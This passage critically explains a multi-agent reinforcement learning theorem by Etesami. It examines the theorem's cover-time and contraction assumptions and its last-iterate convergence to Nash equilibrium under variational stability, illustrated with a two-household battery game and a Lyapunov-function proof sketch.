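Some natural versions of the applications also violate the theorem's assumptions. H is the longest expected cover time over all stationary policies, including ones the algorithm never uses. In the small battery game, a household that always saves its charge never reaches the empty-battery state, so H is infinite. H is also infinite in the larger energy model if a household may consume nothing.

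The proof requires H only for policies that satisfy the floor, so restricting the definition to those policies would fix this. But H can then grow as δ shrinks. A household that uses a full battery with probability δ waits 2/δ days on average for it to run empty, or 40 days at δ = 0.05. With H = 40 instead of 4, the minimum run becomes 10,000 times longer, about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ steps. When H is proportional to 1/δ, the minimum run length grows as 1/δ⁸.

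The assumption that distances shrink at every step is also demanding. It requires that a player starting from any two states has some chance of reaching the same state in one step. A robot that moves one cell at a time violates this on all but the smallest grids, because it cannot reach a common cell from two opposite corners in one step. A similar proof would probably work if distances shrank only over several steps, but the theorem requires them to shrink at each one.

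### Convergence of the last iterate

To show convergence to a Nash equilibrium, Etesami also assumes a strict form of variational stability. The game with exploration floors must have a unique equilibrium q*, and at every other profile, the players' joint payoff gradient must make an angle of less than 90° with the direction to q*. The players use the same algorithm, but with step sizes that shrink as t^(−a), where 1/2 < a ≤ 1. Their current policies then converge to q* with probability at least 1 − γ. In the original game, q* is an approximate Nash equilibrium, with an error that goes to zero as the floor does.

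The two households' rewards satisfy the stability condition. If household 1 uses its battery on a share u₁ of days, its average reward is u₁ × (1.5 − 0.5u₂), which rises with u₁. The same holds for household 2, so both learn to use their batteries as much as the floor allows. At δ = 0.05, each uses its battery on 47.5% of days instead of 50%. Either could gain about 0.03 per day by switching alone to a policy without the floor, so they reach approximately a 0.03-Nash equilibrium.

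Few games are this simple. As with the stable equilibria of finite games, the strict condition fails if any player chooses to mix at equilibrium, so the theorem covers only equilibria where all mixing comes from the exploration floor.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that would fall steadily if there were no errors. Here it is half the squared distance between the players' tables and q*. Let G(q) be the pull towards equilibrium, the product of the joint gradient and the direction to q*. It is positive everywhere except at q*. One update changes the Lyapunov function by at most

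−η_t × G(q^t) + errors,

where q^t holds the players' true shares of time under their policies at step t.

The errors come from noisy reward estimates, the gap between believed and true shares, and the length of the step. Their total over the whole run is finite. For example, the gap between believed and true shares shrinks roughly as t^(−1/2). Multiplied by the step size, it contributes about t^(−a−1/2) per step, and the sum of these contributions is finite when a is above 1/2. Since a squared distance cannot be negative, the total pull, Σ η_t × G(q^t), must also be finite.

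Suppose the policies kept returning to the neighborhood of a profile other than q*, where the pull stays above some positive number. Ordinary updates move the policies only in proportion to η_t, and the jumps caused by refreshes have a finite total, so the players could not cross the neighborhood quickly. The step sizes during each late visit would therefore add up to at least a fixed amount. Since the step sizes have an infinite sum, the total pull would be infinite whether the players stayed there or returned infinitely often. This is a contradiction, so q* is the only possible limit.

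The argument rules out every limit other than q* but does not show how quickly the players approach q*. It requires only that G be positive away from equilibrium, however small. If the households gained 0.001 from each extra unit of battery use instead of at least 1.25, the theorem would be the same, although the pull toward q* would be more than a thousand times weaker. The proof also relies on a random time after which every player has visited all of its pairs often enough. It shows that this time is finite but does not bound it.

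It may still be possible to derive a rate for these games. Each player has a single best reply at q* and a payoff that is linear in its own shares, so G grows at least in proportion to the distance from q*. For the households, G is at least 1.25 times their combined shortfall in battery use. In general, this factor depends on the rewards and can be tiny. Etesami does not derive a rate from this bound.
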